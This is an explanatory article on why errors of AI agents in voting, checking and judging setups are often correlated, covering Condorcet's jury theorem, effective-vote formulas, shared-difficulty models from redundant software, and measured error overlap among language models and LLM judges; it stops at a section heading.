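# Engineering error independence into multi-agent AI systems

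## What are independent errors, and why do teams of agents need them?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. An agent is a language model that runs with instructions, tools and a memory of its task, which let it act over several steps. It makes a plan, takes an action such as searching the web or changing a file, reads the result and plans again. An agent's context is everything it can read while it works, including messages from other agents and its own earlier output. A multi-agent system consists of several agents and some way to combine their outputs, check them against each other or pass them from one agent to the next.

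In a vote, several agents answer the same question separately and a program takes the majority answer. In a check, one agent looks for mistakes in another's work. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot CLI, includes a critic that deliberately runs on a different model from the one that wrote the code. In a chain or network, each agent builds on what others have sent it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give the example of an insurer where one agent sorts claims and passes them to another for assessment. Their talks with companies in mid-2026 suggested that few organisations yet link agents across departments on purpose, though coding tools already start several worker agents at once on parts of a task.

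People tend to trust multi-agent systems more than a single agent because several agents seem unlikely to all be wrong about the same thing. How unlikely this is depends on whether their errors are independent.

### Independence, accuracy and variety

Two agents' errors are independent if knowing that one erred on a case does not change the probability that the other erred on it. The chance that both err is then the product of their error rates, so two agents that are each wrong on 10% of cases are both wrong on 1%. If their errors are correlated, they are wrong on the same cases more often than that. At the extreme, both are wrong on the same 10% of cases, and the second agent catches none of the first one's errors.

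For a checker, overall accuracy matters less than accuracy on the cases the other agent got wrong. A checker that is accurate overall can still approve most of the other agent's errors if it would have made the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) reports this effect in a test where one model marked the answers of others. The marking model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had chosen the same one.

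Accurate agents can still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses where the right choice was already known. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the errors always coincide, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would have reached about 98%.

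In the same test, the errors of five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were much less correlated, at 0.20. The models were also much less accurate, averaging 66% individually and scoring 70.5% when they voted. Accuracy and error independence are separate properties, and a team needs both, so the weak panel's more independent errors are not enough reason to choose it over the strong one.

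Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that they make the same errors. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models answering a set of four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give a match a third of the time.

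Differences in meaning between agents' answers are also a poor guide to whether the agents make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how far each pair of models differed in meaning. It then scored how often the same pairs chose the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, with zero representing chance. Pairs whose answers were most alike in meaning scored 0.141, and pairs whose answers were least alike scored 0.139. A second measure used a compression program to look for regularities in the order of the text that both models had in common. The closest pairs by this measure scored 0.167, and the most distant scored 0.086. Some differences between outputs therefore do help predict shared errors, but a reader would not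 spot them.

"Diversity" can mean a spread of opinions or errors that fall in different places. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) uses the word only in the second sense. Its fitted statistical model gave each language model's predictions a weight. The weights rose with the independence of a model's errors (a rank correlation of 0.48) but had almost no relation to its individual accuracy (−0.08). A mediocre forecaster can be useful to a crowd if its errors differ from those of the other forecasters.

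### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists what his theorem assumes:

- There are exactly two options, one of them correct, and every voter chooses one.
- The majority decides.
- All voters have the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half.
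- No voter's choice depends on another's or on any outside factor.

Given these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With enough tosses, the share of correct ones settles near *p*, so the majority is right when *p* is above one half. If *p* is below one half, the probability that the majority is right falls with every added pair of voters and approaches 0.

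For *n* voters, the probability of a correct majority is the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of

C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. Take five independent agents, each right 80% of the time. Exactly three are right with probability 20.48%, exactly four with probability 40.96%, and all five with probability 32.77%. The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time, and the error rate has dropped from 20% to under 6%. Eleven such agents would reach 98.8%.

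If the five agents are instead identical copies of one agent and always give the same answer, the majority is right exactly when that agent is right, which is 80% of the time. The team uses five times as much computation as a single agent and is no more accurate.

The reliability of a unanimous vote changes even more. Five independent agents are all wrong in one case out of 3,125, and when they all agree, the odds that they are right are 1,024 to 1. Five identical copies agree on every case, so the odds remain 4 to 1. The vote count is five to nil in both situations, so it can't be used on its own to tell them apart.

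Copies of a model seldom behave identically, because most systems choose each word with some randomness, but this randomness usually adds little to the accuracy of a vote among them. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models judge yes-or-no cases several times over. They estimated a median latent correlation of 1.00 between repeated runs, meaning the correlation between the unobserved scores that they assumed to lie behind the votes. A vote among three runs of the same model brought almost no improvement. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested up to 30 copies, using 13 open-weight models. Going from 2 copies to 30 raised the accuracy of the vote by between 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Two of the models, which reason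 at length before they answer, gained more, with increases of 7.2 and 2.8 points from one copy to 30.

The reason is that questions differ in difficulty. Fortuna and Bertalanič treat one model's repeated answers to a given question as independent, but let the chance of a correct answer vary by question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on four fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 80%, the same as in the example above. Five copies that vote will be right 99.9% of the time on the easy questions and 5.8% of the time on the hard ones, or 81.1% overall. Voting makes the model more consistent, so it is wrong more often on the hard questions. Adding more copies would eventually bring the total back down to 80%.

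### Where dependence comes from

Agents that never communicate can still make dependent errors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out the opposite assumption as a mistake. A secret ballot stops jurors' votes from influencing one another, but all the jurors heard the same witness. If one juror reaches the wrong verdict, that is some reason to suspect that the witness was misleading and that the others are therefore wrong too. Agents have much more in common than a single witness, and designers have a different measure for nearly every source of dependence.

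| Source of dependence | How agents come to err together | Design measure aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | The same question tends to draw the same answer from every copy | Different models |
| Overlapping training data | Separately built models learn the same falsehood or have the same gap | Different training sources |
| The same input or evidence | One misleading document misleads every agent that reads it | Separate roles, so that agents examine different material or ask different questions of it |
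| Influence between agents | An agent reads another's answer and adopts it | Information isolation, which keeps that answer out of its context |
| The same hard cases | Some questions defeat most agents, whatever their origin | None of this kind |

The measures overlap. Isolation can also keep a suspect document away from some of the agents, and changing the model usually changes some of the training data. A measure may not make errors more independent, even when there is good reason to expect it to. GitHub justifies its critic by saying that a different model is "less likely to share the same blind spots". *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) started from a similar expectation and compared the errors of models from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family (a model family is a group of models from one developer with a common design or training lineage).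 The Gemma model and the larger Qwen model had more similar errors than any other pair of different models in the study, including the two Qwen models. Using different models is therefore weak evidence of independence until someone has compared their errors.

Shared difficulty is in the table because it produces correlated errors, just as a shared model does. Changing the team doesn't remove it, because the difficulty is in the case itself. A blurred scan, for example, is hard for any agent to read. Better evidence, a more capable model or a human expert may help, but they do so by making each agent right more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dilemma this creates for jury theorems. Among cases that are alike in every shared circumstance, such as all trials with an honest-seeming witness who is lying, jurors plausibly err independently. But in those trials most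 jurors will probably be wrong, so a larger jury is more likely to convict the wrong person.

However, difficulty does not fully explain why models fail together. Hossain and colleagues estimated how hard each item was from the errors of the small open-weight models, then adjusted for it. On their main benchmark, the average correlation between the leading models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. The leading models were failing together on items that weaker models did not get wrong especially often, and the experiment could not establish why.

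### Common causes and propagation

Four of the five sources in the table are common causes, which affect several agents at once without anything passing between them. The fifth is influence, in which one agent's error spreads to others. Safety engineers made this distinction for machinery and redundant software well before language models existed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines common cause failures as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause, and notes that they make redundancy less effective. The standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, has a wider category of "dependent failures", which includes both common cause failures and cascading failures. The joint probability of dependent failures is not the simple product of their separate probabilities.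 For agents, a common-mode failure is the joint failure that a common cause produces, and an error cascade is a sequence in which other agents accept one agent's error and pass it on.

Reid and colleagues illustrate propagation with a travel booking. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent in plain prose but leaves out the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The mistake began with the incomplete message and grew when the booking agent guessed the missing details, although the two agents shared no misconception. If the company had instead asked five separate agents to book the trip from an out-of-date staff directory, all five might have picked the wrong airport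 without communicating.

Reid and colleagues use the term "false consensus" for agents that agree on a wrong conclusion, and trace it to two pathways. The agents may share a model, training heritage or prompt, or they may drift towards what the others appear to think. The results can look the same from outside, but one way to tell them apart is to cut the messages between the agents and run the case again. If the agents still make the same mistake, the cause is something they share, and isolating them will not fix it. If only one agent still makes the mistake, it was spreading through the messages.

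A common cause and the spread of errors between agents can both contribute to one failure. An agent that receives a flawed plan from another copy of the same model is likely to have trouble noticing the flaw because it might well have written the same plan. A common cause can therefore make it easier for an error to spread.

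## How much reliability is lost when errors are correlated?

Most real teams fall between fully independent agents and identical copies of one agent. Where a team falls depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated and how the shared errors are spread across cases.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose *n* agents vote, each is right with probability *p*, and every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ. Score a right vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0. One vote then has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and two votes have covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The share of right votes is the average of the *n* scores. To find its variance, add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divide by *n*²:

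*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* · [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With independent votes, ρ is 0 and the bracket equals 1. Correlation makes the bracket larger, which has the same effect on the variance as shrinking the panel. A panel of *m* independent votes has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*, and setting the two expressions equal gives *m*, the effective number of votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten votes with ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent votes. Adding more votes raises this figure toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is 2 here. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states the same limit in terms of variance, which never falls below ρ*p*(1 − *p*) however many agents vote.

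Panels of language models have usually been worth two to four independent votes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges, which makes their ten votes worth 3.51, even when all ten agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, and the panel was not meaningfully better than its best single member on any dataset. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels on e-commerce data, 21 combinations of model and prompt had an average correlation of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 votes. That panel still beat each of its members, so a panel worth only a few independent votes can still be useful. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel helped less than adding a new family.

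The effective number of votes measures how much the share of correct votes varies, and it can mislead as a guide to the majority's accuracy. The model in the earlier example gets most easy questions right and most hard ones wrong. Its copies have an error correlation of 0.56, so a large number of them would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes, yet their majority would be no more accurate than a single copy. Calculating how often a majority fails requires knowing how the errors are distributed over the cases.

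### Shared difficulty

Engineers at NASA wanted very reliable software for tasks such as flight control. The idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, run all of them on each input and take the majority output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how much reliability this method loses when errors are correlated. They showed that the versions' failures would be correlated even if the teams worked in complete isolation.

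They defined θ(*x*) as the proportion of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on input *x*. Two versions picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The second is the increase in that rate due to shared difficulty, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

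Suppose versions fail with probability 0.05 on 90% of tasks and 0.55 on the other 10%. The average failure rate is 10%, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 1% of tasks. They actually both fail on 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, which is 3.25 times as high. When one version fails, the probability that the task is a hard one rises from 10% to 55%. This raises the second version's chance of failure from 10% to 32.5%, even though the two versions don't communicate.

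Adding versions can also make a majority vote less reliable. In the same example, a majority of three versions fails on 6.4% of tasks, a majority of five on 6.0% and a majority of seven on 6.1%. As the number grows further, the failure rate climbs back to 10%, because more than half of all versions fail on the hard tasks, so a large enough vote fails on them too. In an example constructed by Eckhardt and Lee, seven versions were the best number. They also proved that a majority is on average at least as reliable as one version if no input makes more than half of the possible versions fail.

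When failures are rare and the target is strict, even a weak correlation greatly increases the number of versions needed. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, in which even the hardest inputs made only a tenth of the versions fail. Five independent versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the shared difficulty Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it took seventeen. The correlation between versions in their example is only about 0.03, yet two versions fail together about 145 times as often as they would if they were independent.

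The same mathematics applies to repeated samples from a language model. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that the correlation between samples equals the variance of the model's success rate across questions, divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average success rate. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across their 13 models. Five samples were therefore worth between 1.06 and 1.40 independent votes, and thirty samples between 1.07 and 1.53.

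### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from a different method of development, such as another programming language or testing regime. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

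P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) · (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Two different methods can fail together less often than independence would predict, because the covariance between their failure rates across tasks can be negative, whereas a variance can't. Suppose method A is unreliable on one tenth of tasks, as in the example above, and method B is equally unreliable on a different tenth. Each still fails on 10% of tasks overall, but both fail together on only 0.75%, compared with 1% under independence.

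Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubted that negative covariance had much practical use. The only example they could cite came from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted the errors, and they saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. Mixing methods can still help when the covariance is positive. If two methods are equally reliable but tend to fail on different tasks, a mixed pair will on average fail together less often than a pair from one method.

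Combining agents built by different methods does not always improve reliability. A second method may fail in different places but so much more often that the mixed pair is worse than two versions from the better method. The result for pairs also does not carry over to majority votes. Littlewood and colleagues note that three methods, all equally reliable on average, can produce a worse two-out-of-three vote than a single method would. A designer therefore has to measure how often the particular agents in a team fail together.

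### The one-factor model

Li and Hai analyse committees that approve or reject proposals, using a model that banks use for loans that default together. Each agent has an unobserved score on each case:

*Z*ᵢ = √ρ · *W* + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

*W* is the same for every agent and represents whatever makes the case misleading to all of them, while εᵢ is specific to agent *i*. Both are drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The latent correlation is ρ. An agent is right if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below *x*. This cutoff makes each agent right with probability *p*.

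In a very large committee, half the agents have an ε below zero and half above. The majority is therefore right whenever √ρ · *W* is below the cutoff, and wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

For *p* = 0.8, the cutoff is 0.84. If ρ = 0.6, the majority is wrong whenever *W* exceeds 0.84/0.775, or 1.09, which happens in 13.9% of cases. A single agent is wrong in 20% of cases, so using an unlimited number of agents would remove less than a third of the errors.

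The formula for the effective number of votes uses the correlation between votes, not the latent correlation, which is larger. A latent correlation of 0.6 produces a correlation of about 0.37 between the votes of agents that are right 80% of the time, but only 0.27 if the agents are right 95% of the time. When errors are rare, agents can therefore share a strong common factor even if their votes are only modestly correlated.

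Li and Hai measured the latent correlation using 174,384 votes from 28 models, 20 of them open-weight and 8 available through company APIs. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, whether a program worked and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Half of the maths solutions contained one planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the 357 programs had a bug that made them fail a test. Each model voted on every item four times. For each pair of voters, Li and Hai estimated the latent correlation that best explained how often both approved the same item.

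For repeated samples of one model, the latent correlation had a mean of 0.84 and a median of 1.00. Pairs of open-weight models from different families averaged 0.58 on good proposals and 0.60 on bad ones, with most values between 0.24 and 0.85. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among infinitely many agents would have 21% of a single agent's error rate at a correlation of 0.24 and 90% at 0.85.

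These estimates are rough because a latent correlation can't be estimated for a model that approves or rejects nearly everything, and because about three quarters of the fitted correlation matrices needed a numerical correction before Li and Hai could use them. Still, real committees behaved much as the statistical model predicts. Enlarging a committee from 3 to 25 different models reduced its losses by 11% to 21% on three of the tasks. On the maths task, where many of the small models were close to guessing, losses rose slightly.

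### Unanimity and voting thresholds

Instead of using a majority vote, an organisation that fears bad approvals may require every agent to approve, and one that fears missing good ideas may accept a proposal if a single agent approves it. Correlation makes each rule worse at preventing the mistake it is meant to avoid. Suppose five agents each approve a bad proposal 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five approve it in 0.03% of cases. With a latent correlation of 0.6, they do so in 3.6% of cases, over a hundred times as often. Similarly, if each agent wrongly rejects 20% of good proposals, the same correlation raises the proportion rejected by all five, and so missed under the single-approval rule, from 0.03% to 3.6%.

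Correlation also changes how much evidence a given vote count provides. The table shows the odds that a proposal is good after a vote by five agents, each right 80% of the time, if good and bad proposals are equally common.

| Approvals out of five | Independent agents | Latent correlation of 0.6 | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | Cannot occur |
| 4 | 64 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 | Cannot occur |
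| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

The best threshold is the smallest number of approvals at which the odds that a proposal is good exceed the harm of a wrong acceptance divided by the harm of a wrong rejection. Suppose a wrong acceptance does three times as much harm, so the odds must exceed 3 to 1. Three approvals from independent agents are enough, because they give odds of 4 to 1. At a latent correlation of 0.6, three approvals give odds that are too low, and the threshold rises to four.

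Li and Hai show that a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence of quality than a near-unanimous one when agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. In one of their examples, approval by eight of nine agents was better evidence than approval by all nine. When one agent in such a committee wrongly approves a bad proposal, the others tend to approve it too, while a good proposal often still draws a dissenting vote.

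Li and Hai also tested how much a designer gains by accounting for correlation. They estimated error rates and correlations from half of the items, chose a threshold for each committee and measured the losses on the other half. They weighted false acceptances between a quarter and four times as heavily as false rejections. Majority voting lost 60.25 units. Choosing the threshold using these weights, while assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50, and adding the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. The weights therefore accounted for 82% of the improvement and the correlations for 18%, although the two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases.

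Modelling dependence was more useful for predicting how much a committee would lose. The predictions explained 97% of the variation in losses when they included correlation and 84% when they assumed independence. A team that can't measure correlations can still get most of the benefit of a better threshold by considering costs, but it will tend to misjudge how safe the committee is. A better threshold does little for committees made of repeated samples of a single model. Li and Hai's full method reduced their losses by only 2%, compared with 20% for committees that included different models.

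### Do repeated samples of one model err independently?

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Six Sigma Agent* that samples can be treated as independent. Their system breaks a business task, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into very small steps. Five agents carry out each step, rising to as many as thirteen when the vote is close. The system groups answers with the same meaning and picks one from the largest group. Patel and colleagues assume that runs with different random seeds err independently because the randomness sends them down different paths, and that errors on small steps tend to be scattered. Under independence, if each agent errs 5% of the time, a majority of five errs on 0.12% of steps. For thirteen agents, they report 3.4 errors per million, the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing.

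The system's votes suggest that cutting the task into small steps did not even out the difficulty. Doing so might have reduced correlation, because by Eckhardt and Lee's result, errors are independent if every case is equally hard. Five independent agents, each with a 5% error rate, would produce two or more wrong answers on 2.3% of steps. Patel and colleagues report contested votes on about 11% of steps, ranging from 8% for financial documents to 14% for contracts. Some of these steps may have had no clear right answer, but that ambiguity is also a difficulty the agents share.

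The reported error rates can't show how much reliability is lost because, according to an appendix, they were calculated with the binomial formula, which assumes independence. The correlations Patel and colleagues measured were well above zero. For one model, the correlation was 0.42, and it fell to 0.18 when they set the temperature (the amount of randomness in the output) to 0.7. For agents from different families, it was 0.08.

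Their paper's formula for correlated errors treats the agents as identical in a fraction ρ of cases and independent in the rest, so the error rate is at least ρ times that of a single agent. If a single agent has a 5% error rate, this minimum is about 9,000 errors per million for ρ = 0.18 and 4,000 for ρ = 0.08. The paper concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but this is an algebra mistake, because the expression it uses gives the smallest permissible value of 1 − ρ, not the largest permissible value of ρ. Thirteen agents would meet the target only if the correlation were at most about 0.00005. Li and Hai's one-factor model gives a lower error rate, but even an infinite committee with a vote correlation of 0.08 would make about 600 errors per million.

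Other measurements of repeated sampling are even less favourable. Fortuna and Bertalanič found correlations of 0.64 to 0.93 within single models, far above 0.18. When they raised one model's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, the correlation fell, but the vote became no more accurate because the additional variety consisted of wrong answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents and reports that voting over three identical calls changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes the same problem in competition mathematics, where a model with a fixed prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes.

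The best evidence on the other side is that voting among samples has sometimes worked very well. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which voting raised accuracy on school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points, and concludes that the samples' errors were closer to independent than to identical. But when there are many possible answers, voting can produce a large gain even if errors are not independent. If a model gives the right number 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the right number wins the vote even though most votes are wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, by contrast, every wrong vote supports the same wrong answer.

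Reasoning before answering also affects error correlation. When Li and Hai let five models reason step by step about factual claims, the latent correlation between samples of one model fell from 1.00 to 0.80, still about twice the 0.38 between different models under the same conditions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning over 74,944 samples and found that reasoning made them wrong less often but concentrated their remaining errors, leaving fewer scattered errors for a vote to remove.

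Repeated sampling is most useful for occasional slips on questions with many possible answers. It is poorly suited to many of the small steps in a business process, such as approving an invoice or choosing a queue for a complaint, because they have few possible wrong answers.

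## Do models from different developers and training sources make different mistakes?

Combining models from different companies helps if repeated samples of one model mostly repeat its mistakes. However, Li and Hai found a latent correlation of about 0.6 between model families, which is still far from independence, and knowing who developed a model does little to predict which mistakes it will make. Researchers also disagree about how much of the remaining overlap comes from how developers build models and how much comes from questions that are hard for any model.

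### Measuring shared mistakes

Because raw agreement includes questions that both models got right, Kim and colleagues counted matching answers only where both were wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions but subtract the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. They call the result chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

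(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, answering questions with *k* options each, chance agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*k* − 1)

The first term is the probability that both are right. The second is the probability that both are wrong and happen to pick the same one of the *k* − 1 wrong options. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as chance predicts, negative if they agree less often, and 1 if they always give the same answer.

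The table shows four imaginary pairs of models, each answering 100 questions with four options. Both models in a pair have the same accuracy.

| Pair | Accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Raw agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81 | 1 | 0.3 (on average) | 81.3% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 88 | 8 | 6 | 94% | 0.68 |
| C | 60% | 50 | 30 | 24 | 74% | 0.56 |
| D | 60% | 50 | 30 | 0 | 50% | 0.15 |

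The models in pair A err independently, while those in pair C fail together on 30 questions, compared with the 16 expected if they were independent, and usually give the same wrong answer. Yet raw agreement is higher for pair A than for pair C. It is only slightly higher for pair B than for pair A, although pair B's models fail together eight times as often as pair A's.

Both measures can miss that two models fail on the same questions. Both models in pair D fail on the same 30 questions but never give the same wrong answer, so their agreement on joint errors is zero and their CAPA is low. Yet someone who needs at least one of the two models to be right is no better off with pair D than with pair C. An older measure, error consistency, depends only on whether each answer was right or wrong, and would be 0.58 for both pairs. The appropriate measure depends on whether the danger is that both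 models give the same wrong answer or that neither gives the right one.

The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities each model assigns to the answer options, instead of just the answer it chooses. Two models that assign 51% and 49% to the same option may choose different answers, but this version doesn't count this as complete disagreement.

### Developers and accuracy

Kim and colleagues found the 60% agreement on joint errors among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also analysed 349 models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of that leaderboard's 12,032 questions have ten options, so random choices among the wrong answers would match only 12.7% of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, their answers matched 42.3% of the time, and every pair exceeded the random rate.

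They then used a regression to separate several influences on this figure. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement on joint errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points. On HELM, the effect of a shared developer was only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a much larger effect there. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points.

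Strong models may share more errors because they make different kinds of mistakes than weak models do. Kim and colleagues note that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models may tend to choose those. A weak model's wrong answers are more likely to include random guesses.

Some models sold by different companies are very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A customer who bought the second model to check the first would have gained almost nothing.

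Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors become more similar as accuracy rises. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. Average CAPA rose from the weakest group to the strongest on both benchmarks. They left out pairs from the same developer, so similarities between a developer's own models could not have caused the rise.

Most of the models in these two papers came out in 2024 or earlier, but newer ones show similar overlap, including the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Grok, using a stricter baseline than random choice. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide, so a question with one tempting wrong option raised the expected overlap. On average, pairs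 still shared wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted. Their compression measure still predicted this overlap on all ten benchmarks after they adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning (the average rank correlation between distance and overlap was −0.22). However, the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't account for some questions being harder than others.

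### Judges and teachers

Shared mistakes matter when one model marks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions. The models also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which gave their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble accurate judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

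In one case, a large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model, from Meta, 67%. Their actual accuracies on the multiple-choice test were 41% and 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order. Judges also favor similar models from other developers, so the common precaution of not letting a model judge itself may not remove the bias, even if the judge comes from another company. Kim and colleagues also found that judges understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because they marked down right answers that they would not have given.

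Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from labels written by a smaller one. The smaller model has already been trained on the task, so it starts out more accurate. Over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%.

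The improvement was greater on tasks where the two models made less similar mistakes (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the accuracy gap between them). To find out why, Goel and colleagues also trained the larger models on correct labels. On test questions that the weak supervisor got right and this correctly trained version got wrong, the supervisor's student was right 42% of the time, compared with about 12% on questions that the supervisor and the correctly trained version both got wrong. The student had therefore picked up some of the smaller model's distinct knowledge. Goel and colleagues do not claim that dissimilarity causes the improvement, since proving it would require a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

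### What different training can change

A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then adjusts its behaviour, for example by training it on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning). Either stage can lead models from different developers to share errors. Developers take much of their pre-training text from the same public web, so several models can separately learn the same popular misconception. A developer may also train a model on another model's outputs, on purpose or because the web now contains so much machine-written text, and the new model may pick up the other's errors along with its skills. Finally, developers may use similar data for instruction tuning.

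Some evidence suggests that instruction tuning makes models from different developers more similar. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models, which have only had pre-training. They also compared two models from the Falcon3 family that differ in architecture. One is a transformer, the usual design, which compares each word with the words before it. The other uses Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text. Before instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer was more similar to the Falcon Mamba model (a CAPA of 0.06) than to Meta's Llama (0.04) or to a model from the French company Mistral (0.02). Among the instruction-tuned versions, it was more similar to Llama (0.17) and Mistral (0.16) than to the Falcon Mamba model (0.11).

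Goel and colleagues infer that architecture may matter less than training. Their figures only partly support this, because the instruction-tuned Mamba model was much less similar to Llama and Mistral (0.07 and 0.06) than the Falcon transformer was. A comparison of so few models can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of differences in training.

Most comparisons between models cannot isolate the effect of the training text, because finished products from two companies also differ in design, size and instruction tuning. Goel and colleagues ran one small controlled test on fine-tuning data (the additional examples used to adapt a model to a task). They split the examples for each task into two random halves, both correctly labeled. Training on one half instead of the other changed only about 10% to 11% of a model's yes-or-no predictions.

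This is probably near the minimum effect of separate data, because both halves came from the same source and the model had the same pre-training each time. Predictions can also change without errors becoming more independent, since some of the new answers may be wrong on questions that other models also miss. A stronger test would be to pre-train one design several times on text from different sources and measure how often the resulting models get the same questions wrong.

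### Similar ideas in open-ended answers

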